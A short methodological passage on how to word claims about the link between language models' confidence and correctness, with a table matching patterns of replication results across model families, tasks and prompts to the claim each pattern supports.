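Researchers can attribute a difference to the prompt only if they test more than one prompt and collect several replies to each. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) explains that the effect of the wording can't be separated from random variation between replies when each prompt has only one reply.

Once researchers have fixed the threshold for a weak or useful link between confidence and correctness, they can choose the claim that matches the whole pattern of results. Many replications with six model families will fit only the last row of the table.

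| Pattern of results | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The prediction interval for a new family stays on one side of the threshold, no single family determines the result, and differences between tasks, modalities and prompts are too small to matter | **General:** the finding should hold for similar families, tasks and modalities |
| Several models from one family agree across tasks and prompts, and a direct test shows that other families differ | **General within a family:** the finding applies to that family, which the claim must name |
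| The link differs between tasks or modalities by more than the smallest meaningful amount, in the same direction across families and after matching for difficulty | **Dependent on task or modality:** the claim must name the tasks or modalities. If the direction varies between families, it must name those too |
| The link crosses the threshold when researchers change the wording, scale or extraction rule but keep the models and questions the same | **An artefact of the prompt:** the finding describes that way of measuring confidence, not what the model can tell about its answers |
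| The interval for the average is clear, but the prediction interval includes both weak and useful links | **Unsettled for new families:** the claim can cover the average, but not the next family |
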